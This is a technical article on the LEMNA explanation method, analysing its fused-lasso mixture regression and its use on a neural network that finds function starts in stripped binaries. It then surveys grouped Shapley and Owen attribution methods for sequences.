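Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

The sum runs from j = 2 to M, and the analyst chooses S, which limits the total for the whole sequence. A run of equal coefficients adds nothing to the sum. A rise from 0 to 0.5 followed by a fall back to 0 adds 1, whether the raised part is one byte wide or ten. The constraint therefore favours blocks of similar scores over isolated peaks.

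For example, a function of four positions might output 1 if positions 2 and 3 are both kept, and 0 otherwise. Four of the 16 possible masks then give an output of 1. The table shows a linear surrogate with a constant term, fitted to all 16 masks with equal weight.

| Limit S | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more (plain regression) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
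| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 58% |
| 0.0001 | 0.249975 | 0.250025 | 0.250025 | 0.249975 | 33% |

The coefficients of the plain regression rise by 0.5 and then fall by 0.5, a total change of 1, so a limit S of 1 or more has no effect. For smaller limits, positions 1 and 4 each get a coefficient of 1/4 − S/4, and positions 2 and 3 each get 1/4 + S/4.

Plain regression already gives positions 2 and 3 equal scores. The constraint only moves credit from them to two positions that the function ignores, and it does not represent the interaction between positions 2 and 3. When every position is kept, all three surrogates predict 0.75, but the true output is 1. All three also give some credit for keeping position 2 without position 3.

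The constraint helps more when the data are noisy. If four neighbouring bytes have equal effects and their estimates have independent errors, giving them one shared coefficient halves the standard error. But the constraint hurts when neighbours have opposite effects. For a function that adds 1 for position 2 and subtracts 1 for position 3, a very small S pushes all four scores close to zero.

*Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso* (Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues, 2005) introduced the technique for features that have a meaningful order, with examples from protein measurements and gene expression. The paper's version penalises both the size of the coefficients and the differences between neighbours, so it produces blocks of equal scores separated by zeros. LEMNA's printed constraint omits the size penalty, so it doesn't pull the scores of irrelevant features to zero. In the row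 for S = 0.5, a size penalty that lowered every coefficient by 0.125 would give (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which again singles out the two positions that matter.

### Fitting several linear models at once

A mixture regression consists of K linear models, called components, and gives each data point a probability of belonging to each one. *An ℓ₁-oracle inequality for the Lasso in finite mixture of multivariate Gaussian regression models* (2014) describes the usual setting, in which the data come from several subpopulations that each follow their own regression. In LEMNA, all the data come from one network, and the components are meant to cover different parts of its curved boundary.

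For an altered input xᵢ with output yᵢ, the model is

yᵢ ~ Σ πₖ N(βₖxᵢ, σₖ²)

The sum runs over the K components, and N is a normal distribution. Component k has coefficients βₖ, a variance σₖ² for the outputs around its predictions, and a mixing weight πₖ. The mixing weights add up to 1.

If we knew which component each point belonged to, we could fit every component by ordinary regression. If we knew the components, we could work out which one each point probably belonged to. LEMNA knows neither, so it uses expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between the two:

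1. Remove random subsets of the features, as LIME does, and record the network's output for each altered input.
2. Guess starting values for the coefficients, variances and weights.
3. Assign the points. The probability that point i belongs to component k is πₖN(yᵢ; βₖxᵢ, σₖ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the components.
4. Refit the components. The new πₖ is the average of these probabilities over all the points, and the new σₖ² is the average squared error weighted by them. The new βₖ minimises the squared error on the component's own points, subject to the fused lasso constraint.
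5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the components stop changing.
6. Choose the component that best fits the boundary near the original input, and rank the features by its coefficients.

Suppose two components have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.5. For a point with an output of 1, the first component predicts 0.9 and the second predicts 0. Step 3 assigns the point to the first component with a probability of 88%. As the components fit their points better, their variances shrink and the assignments become more definite.

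Guo and colleagues give no formula for choosing the best component in step 6. It could be the one with the smallest error on the original input or the one with the highest probability in step 3, and these can differ. Suppose the network outputs 0.99 for the original input. A broad component with a weight of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 predicts 0.90, while a narrow one with a weight of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 predicts 0.98. The narrow component has the smaller error, 0.01 compared with 0.09, but the broad one has the higher probability, 66%.

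Both rules choose the component using the network's output for the original input. With six components, one may match that output by chance, so a small error at this point is weak evidence that that component's coefficients are right.

For a network with more than two classes, LEMNA fits a separate mixture for each class. Guo and colleagues needed about ten seconds to explain one input, and about two and a half hours to explain 25,040 sequences of bytes with 30 parallel threads. The time grows with the length of the input. Warnecke and colleagues needed about an hour to explain an Android app with 530,000 features.

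### Where the nonlinearity comes from

Guo and colleagues also write the mixture as a weighted sum, y = Σ πₖ(βₖx + εₖ), where εₖ is random noise. The weights πₖ are the same for every input, so the average prediction is (Σ πₖβₖ)x. This is a single linear model, however many components the mixture has, and its coefficients are weighted averages of the components' coefficients.

In a mixture of experts, the weights depend on the input. *Functional Mixtures-of-Experts* (2022) describes one in which a gating network sets the weights and EM fits the whole model with lasso penalties. Such a model can use different components in different regions, so its prediction can follow a curve. LEMNA's introduction cites a paper on mixtures of experts for mixture regression, but LEMNA's formulas contain no gating network.

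Guo and colleagues state that with enough data, a mixture regression can approximate a non-linear boundary almost perfectly, and cite a survey of mixture distributions. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, cite the same survey for the claim that such mixtures can approximate any probability density. This is a different property, because a mixture can reproduce the spread of the outputs well without predicting which output belongs to which input.

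LEMNA is nonlinear only because it assigns points to different components, based on how well each component predicts a point's output. The points in a component need not be close to each other or to the original input. The loss printed in the paper also has no proximity kernel, so an altered input missing half its bytes counts as much as one missing a single byte.

A mixture of two components, each with a constant term, can match all 16 outputs of the four-position function exactly and still give positions 2 and 3 no credit. One component can predict 0 for every mask and take the 12 masks with an output of 0, while the other predicts 1 for every mask and takes the remaining four. Every position's coefficient is then zero in both components. Positions 2 and 3 are always kept in the second group, so the regression cannot detect their effect there. The mixture's average prediction is 0.25 for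 every mask, a much worse fit than the plain regression.

LEMNA's printed formula has no constant term, which improves the result here because the second component can reach an output of 1 only through its coefficients. To match all four masks, positions 1 and 4 must score zero, and the scores of positions 2 and 3 must add up to 1. Both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) fit perfectly. The absolute differences between neighbouring scores add up to 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the fused lasso with a limit of S = 1 allows only the equal split, as Guo and colleagues intended.

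A classifier whose outputs are mostly near 0 or 1 resembles this example. The components may then separate high outputs from low ones instead of different parts of the boundary. Whether the selected coefficients are still meaningful depends on details such as the constant term and the size of S.

### More parameters than samples

Each component has M coefficients, a variance and a weight, so the mixture has K(M + 2) parameters. Guo and colleagues used six components for sequences of 200 bytes, giving 6 × 202 = 1,212 parameters, which they fitted to 500 altered inputs. On average, each component has about 83 points for estimating its 200 coefficients. Without the constraint, infinitely many sets of coefficients could fit those points exactly.

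The fused lasso is essential for sequences because it greatly reduces the number of values the coefficients can take. Guo and colleagues also explained a classifier of malicious PDF files, which has 135 features in no particular order. They set S to 10,000, which effectively removes the constraint, and again used six components and 500 samples. The model then has 822 parameters with little to restrict them. The effective number is smaller, because many features of a typical file are already zero and removing them changes nothing. The user should still check whether the coefficients depend on which solution the software finds.

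Fitting each class separately means each mixture has fewer parameters. A single mixture for L classes, with M features and K components, would have K + LKM + L²K parameters. With ten classes, 200 features and six components, that is 12,606, compared with 1,212 for each separate mixture.

EM can also settle on a solution that small adjustments cannot improve but that is far from the best one. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *MixLasso* that fitting a mixture of regressions is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their experiments with 100 features and three components used up to 4,000 samples, while LEMNA uses 500 samples for 200 features and six components.

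LEMNA's scores can therefore change with the starting guess as well as the masks. Warnecke and colleagues show a PDF file for which some of the most relevant features in one run had very little relevance in the next. An analyst can find out how much of such a change comes from EM by keeping the recorded outputs and repeating only the fit from several starting guesses.

### What S = 0.0001 means

For byte sequences, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001. Taken literally, this keeps all 200 coefficients of a component within 0.0001 of each other, because the difference between any two cannot exceed the sum of the steps between them. For comparison, if 200 bytes shared an output of 1 equally, each would score 0.005, which is 50 times the permitted difference.

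Nearly equal coefficients can still be in the right order, as in the last row of the table above, but that result relies on having all 16 masks. With 500 random masks, the plain coefficients of positions 1 and 4 each have a standard error of about 0.02. Suppose they come out at −0.01 and 0.01, with the other two at 0.5. Under such a small limit, the best fit then has a single step, between positions 1 and 2, and gives scores of about (0.24993, 0.25003, 0.25003, 0.25003). Position 4, which the function ignores, ties with positions 2 and 3.

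The same thing would usually happen with 200 bytes. Almost the whole limit would go into one step, so all the bytes before some point would have one score and all the bytes after it would have another. But the explanations Guo and colleagues published mark individual bytes at four levels of importance, so their software probably allowed larger differences than the printed formula and setting allow.

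One possible reason is the scale of the inputs. The network receives each byte as a number from 0 to 255. If the regression also used these numbers instead of ones and zeros, a difference of 0.0001 between two coefficients could change the output by up to 0.0255. This would loosen the constraint but not remove it, because the plain regression in the four-position example needs a limit of 1 on the scale of ones and zeros.

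Alternatively, S may have a different role in the software. The public code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, loads the R package genlasso, which follows Tibshirani and Taylor (2010) in tuning the fit with a penalty weight λ instead of a limit S. A large λ suppresses large differences, as a small S does. If the software used 0.0001 as λ, the coefficients in the example would be almost identical to those of plain regression.

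That reading conflicts with the other setting in the LEMNA paper. A λ of 10,000 would force the unrelated PDF features to have almost equal scores, whereas Guo and colleagues say they raised S to relax the constraint. The code's README does not resolve the question. It describes LEMNA as a mixture regression with fused lasso in one place and describes the contents of the same folder as "Fused LASSO regression" in another. For the PDF classifier, the code uses a different mixture model. Anyone who wants to reproduce LEMNA's results should check how the program uses S before copying the published value.

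Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, and their results give some idea of what a tight limit does. They used three components and 500 altered inputs, and set the limit S to 10,000 for two classifiers with unordered features and to 0.001 for two that read sequences. They measured how strongly an explanation's scores concentrate near zero. A higher value means that fewer features stand out, which makes the explanation easier to read.

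| Classifier | Input | S | LEMNA | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | properties of Android apps | 10,000 | 0.681 | 0.757 |
| Mimicus+ | properties of PDF files | 10,000 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| DAMD | instructions of Android apps | 0.001 | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| VulDeePecker | source code | 0.001 | 0.416 | 0.745 |

LEMNA performs about as well as LIME on classifiers where the constraint is off, and much worse where it is on. On VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code, LEMNA gave high scores to a large share of the tokens, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to the fused lasso. In one malicious app, LEMNA scored 2,048 instructions above 0.2 after rescaling, compared with 14 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores cannot all have been equal, because the measure would then have been close to zero. The classifiers also differ in more than the value of S, so varying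 S on a single network would be a cleaner test.

Guo and colleagues varied the settings on one network and found that LEMNA's fidelity scores hardly changed. But they published results only for S = 0.0001 and S = 0.001, with either four or six components. Both values of S are very tight limits if taken literally. Running LEMNA once with one component and once with no constraint would show how much the mixture and the constraint each contribute.

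### What LEMNA leaves unchanged

LEMNA makes its altered inputs as LIME does, by removing features at random without modeling the dependence between them. It applies the fused lasso only after recording the network's outputs, so the fused lasso cannot make the altered inputs more realistic.

Removing related bytes together would address the problem more directly. In the four-position example, treating positions 2 and 3 as one feature makes the function linear, and plain regression gives the pair a score of 1 and the other positions 0. The analyst would have to know which positions belong together, but for program code a disassembler can often identify the instruction boundaries.

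The companion method for images, which Guo, Huang and colleagues published in the same year, also uses a mixture regression, but it replaces the fused lasso with elastic nets, which group strongly correlated features wherever they are in the image. It can balance the penalties differently for different components. A random sampling procedure estimates the parameters, and the analyst sets only an upper limit on the number of components.

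The companion method can also be fitted to many real images at once to describe which pixels matter for a whole class. To explain a single image, it uses the coefficients of one component, assuming that one is enough near the input. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold and suggest combining several components when it fails. They also warn that the method may perform poorly on recurrent networks because it treats features as independent in time.

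In one test of the companion method, they kept only the ten highest-scoring segments of each ImageNet photograph and blanked out the rest. The classifier still chose the right class for 85.6% of the photographs, compared with 66.05% for LIME and 14.2% for SHAP. They suggest that the non-linear approximation may explain the advantage. The test does not separate the mixture's effect from that of the elastic nets, so it only indirectly supports using a mixture in LEMNA.

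## Explaining a network that finds function starts in binaries

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA mainly on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. Compilers follow well-documented conventions around these points, so an expert can judge whether the bytes LEMNA highlights make sense.

### Finding functions in a stripped program

Programmers write a program as a set of functions, each of which does one job and can be called from elsewhere in the program. A compiler translates the functions into machine code, a long run of bytes in which no special byte marks where a function starts. The compiler can record the functions' addresses in separate labels, but developers strip these labels from most released programs. An analyst studying a stripped program has to recover the functions first.

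Much of the later analysis of a binary (a compiled program file) depends on finding where its functions start. *Padding Matters* (Springer, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30 of 61 methods for comparing binaries work function by function. If a tool misses a function start in a piece of malware, such a method may fail to match the malware with its known relatives.

Conventional tools look for byte patterns that often occur at function starts, or follow calls from the program's entry point. But heavily optimised functions often lack the usual patterns, and following calls can miss functions that the program reaches only through a stored address. Koo, Park and Kim (2021) explain in *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem* that optimising compilers also merge functions into their callers, split one function into separate pieces and replace a final call with a plain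 jump.

### The network and LEMNA's copy of it

*BYTEWEIGHT* (Bao, Burket and colleagues, 2014) used machine learning to collect the patterns automatically. The program stores sequences of bytes or instructions in a tree, with the probability that each begins a function. The team also published the dataset of 2,200 binaries that most later studies have used.

A year later, *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, by Shin, Song and Moazzezi, replaced the tree with a bidirectional recurrent network. The network reads the bytes forwards and backwards, so its output for each byte can depend on the bytes on both sides. Shin and colleagues fed it code in 1,000-byte chunks, without first decoding the bytes into instructions. The network halved the error rate of the best earlier learning method on six of eight benchmarks and matched it on the other two. It also processed binaries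 hundreds of times faster.

Shin and colleagues did not release their code, so Guo and colleagues built their own version of the network, with eight hidden units and sequences of 200 bytes. They used the ByteWeight programs, compiled with gcc for 32-bit x86 processors, and trained a separate network for each of the compiler's four optimisation levels, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most). They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. At every level, precision (the share of reported starts that are real) and recall (the share of real starts that the network finds) were above 98.5%.

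They also report 99.99% accuracy at every level, which is less impressive than it sounds because function starts are rare. The error counts at O2 imply that the test set had about 9,000 function starts among 4,174,000 bytes, so a program that always answered "not a start" would be 99.78% accurate. Koo and colleagues attribute the 99.99% to this imbalance. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a better summary because it ignores the bytes that a detector correctly leaves unmarked.

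### One explanation from bytes to scores

The LEMNA paper illustrates the method with a short piece of code, written in hexadecimal:

90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c

The four 90s are no-ops, used here as padding. The last three bytes form one instruction, sub esp, 0x4c, which reserves 76 bytes of memory for the function's local data. The function starts at the byte 83.

1. The network receives the bytes as decimal numbers: 144, 144, 144, 144, 131, 236, 76. It outputs a probability of 0.99 that 131 (hexadecimal 83) is a function start and 0.01 for each of the others.
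2. The analyst gives LEMNA the sequence and the position to explain, which here is that of 83.
3. LEMNA fits its mixture regression to the network's outputs at that position for N = 500 altered copies, some of which lose the 83 itself. The other settings are K = 6 and S = 0.0001.
4. About ten seconds later, the analyst gets the top few bytes as the explanation, coloured from red for the most important to yellow for the least.

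In this example, the most important byte is the 90 just before the start. According to LEMNA, the network relies more on the padding in front of the function than on the instruction that opens it.

### What the highlighted bytes show

Guo and colleagues publish 15 explanations for these networks, seven of which are shown below. The byte in question is the first one in the third column.

| Level | Bytes before | Bytes from the explained position | Instructions | Highlighted | Network's answer |
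|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | c3 | 55 89 e5 | ret; push ebp; mov ebp, esp | standard opening | correct |
| O2 | 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00 | 89 c1 8b 40 0c | padding; mov ecx, eax; … | padding | correct |
| O0 | e9 00 f9 ff ff | 31 ed 5e | jmp; xor ebp, ebp; pop esi | ed 5e | correct |
| O0 | e9 50 fd ff ff | 31 ed 5e | jmp; xor ebp, ebp; pop esi | 50 fd | missed start |
| O2 | 83 c4 1c c3 | 83 ec 1c | add esp, 0x1c; ret; sub esp, 0x1c | 83 ec | correct |
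| O1 | 0f b6 c0 c3 | 83 ec 1c | movzx eax, al; ret; sub esp, 0x1c | c3 | false start |
| O3 | 8d 74 26 00 | 83 ec 1c | padding; sub esp, 0x1c | padding | false start |

The first row has the standard opening, 55 89 e5. The byte 55 saves the caller's frame pointer, which marks the caller's place in memory, and 89 e5 sets a new one for this function. At O0, 95% of functions start with these three bytes, so a simple search would find nearly all of them. At O2 and O3, only about 30% of functions match the well-known patterns.

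One of those patterns is padding. Compilers start functions at addresses that suit the processor and fill the gap before them with instructions that have no effect. Besides the one-byte 90, gcc uses longer ones such as 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00, which copies a register to itself. But gcc also pads before blocks of code inside a function, and in the last row the network reported a function start after such internal padding.

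The third and fourth rows both show the beginning of _start, the routine that runs first when a program is launched. The network found it in the third row and missed it in the fourth. In the fourth row, the jump before _start ends a table of links to library functions, and the same appears to be true in the third. The bytes after e9 encode how far the jump goes, which is 1,792 bytes back in the third row and 688 in the fourth. The two rows differ only in these distances, and LEMNA attributes the miss to 50 fd, which is part of the distance in the fourth row. That makes the explanation plausible, although the rest of the 200-byte sequence may differ too. An analyst could test it by replacing 50 fd with 00 f9 and checking whether the network then finds the start.

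The fifth and sixth rows are harder to interpret. Both contain c3 83 ec 1c, a return followed by an instruction that reserves memory. In the fifth row, a new function begins at that instruction, but in the sixth, the compiler placed the return in the middle of a function. LEMNA highlights 83 ec in one row and c3 in the other. The rows come from different networks, which may rely on different bytes. But the highlighted bytes appear in both inputs, so they can't explain why one answer is right and the other wrong. A person who saw only these four bytes would probably make the same mistake.

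Guo and colleagues chose these examples by grouping identical explanations and picking the cases they considered most representative. They did not report how large the groups were, so the examples do not show how often the networks rely on each pattern.

### Reliance on padding

Guo and colleagues see the match between the highlighted bytes and known compiler conventions as a reason to trust the networks. Later experiments support their finding about padding but undermine the conclusion they drew from it.

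Springer and colleagues rebuilt the detector from LEMNA's code and trained it on Windows programs, in which the padding usually consists of the byte cc. On the 32-bit version of the Chromium browser's main library, its F1 score was 78.8%. They then replaced the padding with random bytes, which doesn't affect how the program runs because the processor never executes the padding. The F1 score fell to 6.1%, and the network found only 3% of the functions.

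This is direct evidence that a network of this design depends on padding, as LEMNA's explanations suggested, although this network was trained on different programs. Such dependence is a weakness in a security tool because malware authors can easily change the padding. Springer and colleagues found that malware called wineloader already uses a different padding byte, c3. Guo and colleagues saw the use of padding as a sign that the network had learned a sound rule, whereas Springer and colleagues call it a spurious correlation. An explanation that highlights padding is compatible with both views, because it shows what the network uses but not whether the pattern will hold in other programs.

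### The repair experiment

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the network's errors. For each false or missed start, they put random values in place of the five bytes that LEMNA ranked as most misleading. In the missed _start, for example, this would remove 50 fd but keep 31 ed 5e, the bytes that the network should have used. They made two to five altered copies for each error, added them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrained the network for 40 epochs (passes through the data).

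| Level | Missed starts, before | Missed starts, after | False starts, before | False starts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |

At O2, total errors fell from 236 to 121. By the same calculation as before, recall rose from 98.8% to about 99.3% and precision from 98.6% to about 99.3%. The gains were uneven, and false starts at O3 barely fell.

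The experiment doesn't show that LEMNA's choice of bytes caused the improvement. The paper reports no control in which the same number of copies had five bytes replaced at random positions. Each altered copy keeps the correct answer and at least 195 of its 200 original bytes, so training on it may help the network handle that input whichever five bytes are changed. The extra training could also have helped by itself.

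A fair control would choose its random positions close to the byte in question. Bytes 100 positions away probably have little influence on the output, so LEMNA could beat random positions from the whole sequence just by picking nearby bytes. Replacing the bytes chosen by LIME would also help show whether LEMNA's more complicated surrogate is worth the effort.

Another concern is that the error counts come from the test set, and the paper mentions no separate set for checking the repaired networks. If Guo and colleagues repaired the same errors they counted, they retrained the networks on slightly altered test inputs and then tested them on the originals. They also tried several numbers of copies. More copies of the missed starts reduced misses but could increase false starts, and at least for O2, they published a setting that kept the two roughly balanced. Testing on new programs would show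 whether the repair helps with code the network has never seen.

Springer and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale. They trained a new network from scratch on programs whose padding they had randomised, so that it couldn't rely on the padding. On 32-bit Chromium, its F1 score was 0.9% with normal padding and 3.1% with random padding. It did better on Conti, a much smaller ransomware program, scoring about 79% in both cases. Removing a misleading pattern from the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that the network will learn a better one.

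### Repeated functions and "new knowledge"

All of LEMNA's results on this task come from a dataset in which the same functions appear many times. Koo and colleagues credit Andriesse, Slowinska and Bos with first pointing this out in *Compiler-Agnostic Function Detection in Binaries* (2017), which introduced the Nucleus detector.

The 2,200 binaries are builds of only 146 programs. Of these, 129 are Linux utilities with 16 builds each, covering two compilers, two processor types and four optimisation levels, and 17 are Windows programs with eight builds each. A training set of gcc builds for one processor type at one optimisation level would therefore contain at most 129 different programs. LEMNA's O2 test set has about 9,000 function starts, which is consistent with that number.

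These programs also share much of their code. More than 100 of the Linux utilities come from one package, coreutils, and use the same library of 776 functions. If a program uses one function from a library file, the linker (the tool that assembles the final program) copies in the whole file. As a result, the utility "yes", which only prints a line of text repeatedly, contains 98 functions.

Koo and colleagues measured how often functions repeat in the 64-bit gcc builds. They replaced constants and jump targets with placeholders, so that functions differing only in their addresses counted as the same. Only 12.1% of the 146,000 functions were then unique. When they trained on nine of the dataset's ten groups and tested on the tenth, 91.4% of the functions in the test group also occurred in the training groups. LEMNA's networks used 32-bit builds of the same utilities, so the overlap was probably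 similar.

To see how the network performs on unfamiliar code, Koo and colleagues trained LEMNA's version on a set of standard benchmark programs and tested it on two servers and an encryption library. Less than 1% of the test functions also occurred in the training data. The table compares this network's F1 scores on gcc builds with those of LEMNA's original networks.

| Level | Original networks, ByteWeight programs | Retrained network, unfamiliar programs |
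|---|---|---|
| O0 | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| O1 | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| O2 | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| O3 | 99.3% | 82.2% |

Besides the repeated functions, the studies differ in that Koo and colleagues used 64-bit code and trained one network for all levels and two compilers. Still, the results are what we would expect if repetition had inflated the original scores. The drop is small at O0, where nearly every function has the standard opening, and large at O2 and O3, where recognising a function seen in training helps most.

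Guo and colleagues use "new knowledge" to mean rules that the networks learned and LEMNA revealed. One of their five examples is that the bytes 31 ed 5e mark the beginning of _start. Another is that a pair of instructions, which load a constant and subtract a nearly equal one, occurs only at the start of two small utility functions for managing memory. Build tools, rather than programmers, add _start and these utility functions to many programs, with almost the same bytes each time. The network has in effect memorised them, and a short list of byte patterns would find them too.

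The other three examples are more general: reserving memory, saving registers and reading the function's first argument. In the last, the network found a function that begins with 8b 44 24 04, and LEMNA ranked the 04 among the most important bytes. That fits the conventions of 32-bit code, where the first argument is four bytes from the top of the stack when a function begins. Such rules could work on any program compiled in the same way. But the network may instead have recognised a particular library function it had seen many times, and LEMNA could highlight the same bytes in either case.

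Repeated functions weaken the claim that an explanation reveals a general rule. The explanation can still be correct, because a network that has memorised a function does use that function's bytes. An analyst could test whether the rule is general by explaining only functions that have no near-copy in the training data, or by searching new programs for the highlighted pattern and counting how often it marks a real function start.

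The repair experiment has the same problem. If the network misses the start of a library function that appears in 20 test programs, that counts as 20 errors, and one successful repair could remove them all. The fall from 236 errors to 121 may therefore involve far fewer different functions.

### Function detection in 2025 and 2026

Analysts still rely mainly on conventional disassemblers, which translate machine code back into instructions. The best known are IDA Pro, a commercial product, and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free. Springer and colleagues compared them with newer tools on the 64-bit version of Chromium, which has about 543,000 functions.

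| Tool | Approach | F1, normal padding | F1, random padding | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA Pro 7.7 | proprietary patterns | 98.4% | 94.1% | 9 hours |
| DeepDi | neural network on instructions | 97.0% | 65.7% | 16 seconds |
| SMDA | following code, plus rules | 95.5% | 88.6% | 36 hours |
| Ghidra 10.0.4 | patterns and code analysis | 92.5% | 92.3% | 7 hours |
| Nucleus | map of calls and jumps | 88.5% | 29.7% | 13 minutes |
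| XDA, improved version | neural network on bytes | 87.0% | 11.5% | 1.4 hours |
| Shin and colleagues' design, rebuilt | neural network on bytes | 84.7% | 19.0% | 7 minutes |

(The times are averages over the 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and DeepDi and XDA ran on a server with a graphics processor.)

The two networks that read raw bytes did worst on normal padding and collapsed on random padding. DeepDi first decodes the bytes into possible instructions, which probably explains why it did better. It is also by far the fastest tool, which helps when processing large numbers of malware samples. Nucleus also depends on padding, although it did not learn to. It decodes the file from beginning to end, so it reads random padding as instructions, and the last of these can include the first bytes of the next function.

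Rankings like this one depend on the test programs and on what counts as a function. In tests by Koo and colleagues, Ghidra had an F1 score of 96.0% and IDA Pro 93.4%, partly because IDA Pro is designed to leave out functions that it cannot reach from the rest of the program. Some of Ghidra's apparent false starts were real functions missing from the list of correct answers. Counting them raised Ghidra's score to 98.0% and lowered IDA Pro's to 91.3%.

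In the same study, the recurrent network still found 696 functions that both Ghidra and IDA Pro missed, 623 of them in an encryption library that contains a lot of hand-written machine code. Each conventional tool found more than 9,000 that the network missed. Koo and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

Finding function boundaries has become a small part of research on AI and binaries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers published since 2015, counts six on finding the boundaries of instructions and functions, compared with 41 on malware detection. It concludes that AI complements conventional analysis, whose results often serve as the models' input. For example, in *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents searched stripped programs for vulnerable functions through an interface built on Ghidra's analysis, so they could look up functions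 that Ghidra had already found.

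## Other ways to attribute a prediction over a sequence

LEMNA removes single bytes at random, then links the scores of neighbouring bytes. An analyst can instead remove whole blocks of a sequence, or score combinations of elements as well as single ones. Researchers have developed both approaches mainly on bank records, hospital data and text, and have also applied Shapley values to the prompts of language models.

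### Grouping elements before scoring them

Dividing a sequence of 200 elements into 20 blocks of ten reduces the number of masks from 2^200 to 2^20, or 1,048,576. A network that processes 1,000 queries per second can evaluate all of them in under 18 minutes, which gives exact Shapley values for the blocks. Sampling ten masks per feature takes 200 queries when the features are blocks, compared with 2,000 when they are single elements.

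Scoring whole blocks loses the detail within each one. In the earlier function of four positions, which needs both position 2 and position 3, blocks of positions 1–2 and 3–4 would score 1/2 each. Dividing each block's score evenly between its positions gives every position 1/4, almost the same result as the tightest fused lasso.

Grouping can also change the total credit a set of elements gets. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if a, b and c are all present. If the three are scored separately, each gets 1/3. If a and b form a block, the block and c get 1/2 each, so the total credit for a and b falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

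*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) groups events by age. It explains a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts from customers' logins, transactions and settings changes. TimeSHAP splits the history into an older and a newer part and computes exact Shapley values for the two parts from four masks. The newer part starts with only the latest event, and the split moves back one event at a time until the older part's Shapley value falls below a tolerance. The events still in the older part are then treated as one feature. Each step needs two new queries because the full and empty masks never change.

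With a tolerance of 0.025, the median history shrank from 138.5 events to 14, counting the old events as one. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean. That is still a large spread for 32,000 masks, although events with scores near zero probably inflate it.

TimeSHAP treats the history as a grid with a column for each event and a row for each feature, such as the amount or the location. It scores an event by replacing its column with average values, and a feature by replacing its row in the same way. It scores cells individually only where an important event meets an important feature, and groups the others. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, this reduces 600 cells to 13 groups.

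For one account, the current transaction scored almost zero, while an event four steps earlier scored 0.48 out of a total output of 0.84. That event was a change of account settings, followed by a login and a transaction, which is a familiar pattern in stolen accounts.

The pruning can wrongly discard old events that have large effects in opposite directions, because their joint score may be close to zero. It also assumes that old events matter least. The function-start network uses the bytes on both sides of a position, so an analyst would have to prune from both ends.

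In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object to the assumption about old events and group time steps anywhere in the sequence. The simplest of their three versions uses windows of fixed length. Another slides a window along the sequence, scores it against everything outside it, and averages the scores of overlapping windows. The dynamic version starts with one window for the whole series and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold, so it describes important stretches in more detail. On hospital records with 62 variables over 120 hours, grouping each ten hours into one window cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

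Nayebi and colleagues consider it an advantage that opposite scores cancel within a window, because this shows that the window is unimportant. That is reasonable if the opposite scores are noise. But if two neighbouring measurements really push the prediction in opposite directions, the window scores near zero and the dynamic version never splits it, so the reader doesn't learn about either measurement.

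Later methods group inputs in similar ways. *DynSurvX* (2026) scores time intervals in patient records to explain survival predictions that change as new measurements arrive. *ShaTS* (2025), which studies faults and attacks in industrial plants, can instead group all readings from one sensor or actuator. This gives 44 scores however long the time window is, but they do not show when a sensor mattered. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments and divides each segment's score by the segment's length to get scores for single time points.

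Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, score both groups of features and the features within them. Like Shapley values, they average a feature's credit over orders of arrival, but they use only orders in which the members of a group arrive together. In the example with a, b and c, if a and b are words in the same phrase, c arrives last in half of the permitted orders and a and b each arrive last in a quarter. So a and b each score 1/4, and c scores 1/2. The scores of a and b add up to the 1/2 that the phrase gets as a block, so a reader can start with phrases and then look at the words inside the ones that matter.

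The number of masks needed depends on the shape of the hierarchy. For 200 elements in 20 blocks, exact Owen values need about 10.7 billion masks, because every subset of a block has to be combined with every set of other blocks. Splitting each group into two roughly equal halves, down to single words, reduces the number to about two thirds of the square of the sequence length, or about 27,000. The hierarchy also has to be sensible, because a poor one gives words credit according to arbitrary boundaries. A parser can supply a sensible hierarchy for a sentence, and a disassembler can supply one for program code.

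### Scoring combinations

Grouping helps only if the analyst can guess which elements belong together. An interaction index measures this for any pair. For elements i and j, the Shapley interaction index is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither i nor j. The first bracket is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The second bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present minus the effect of adding i when j is absent.

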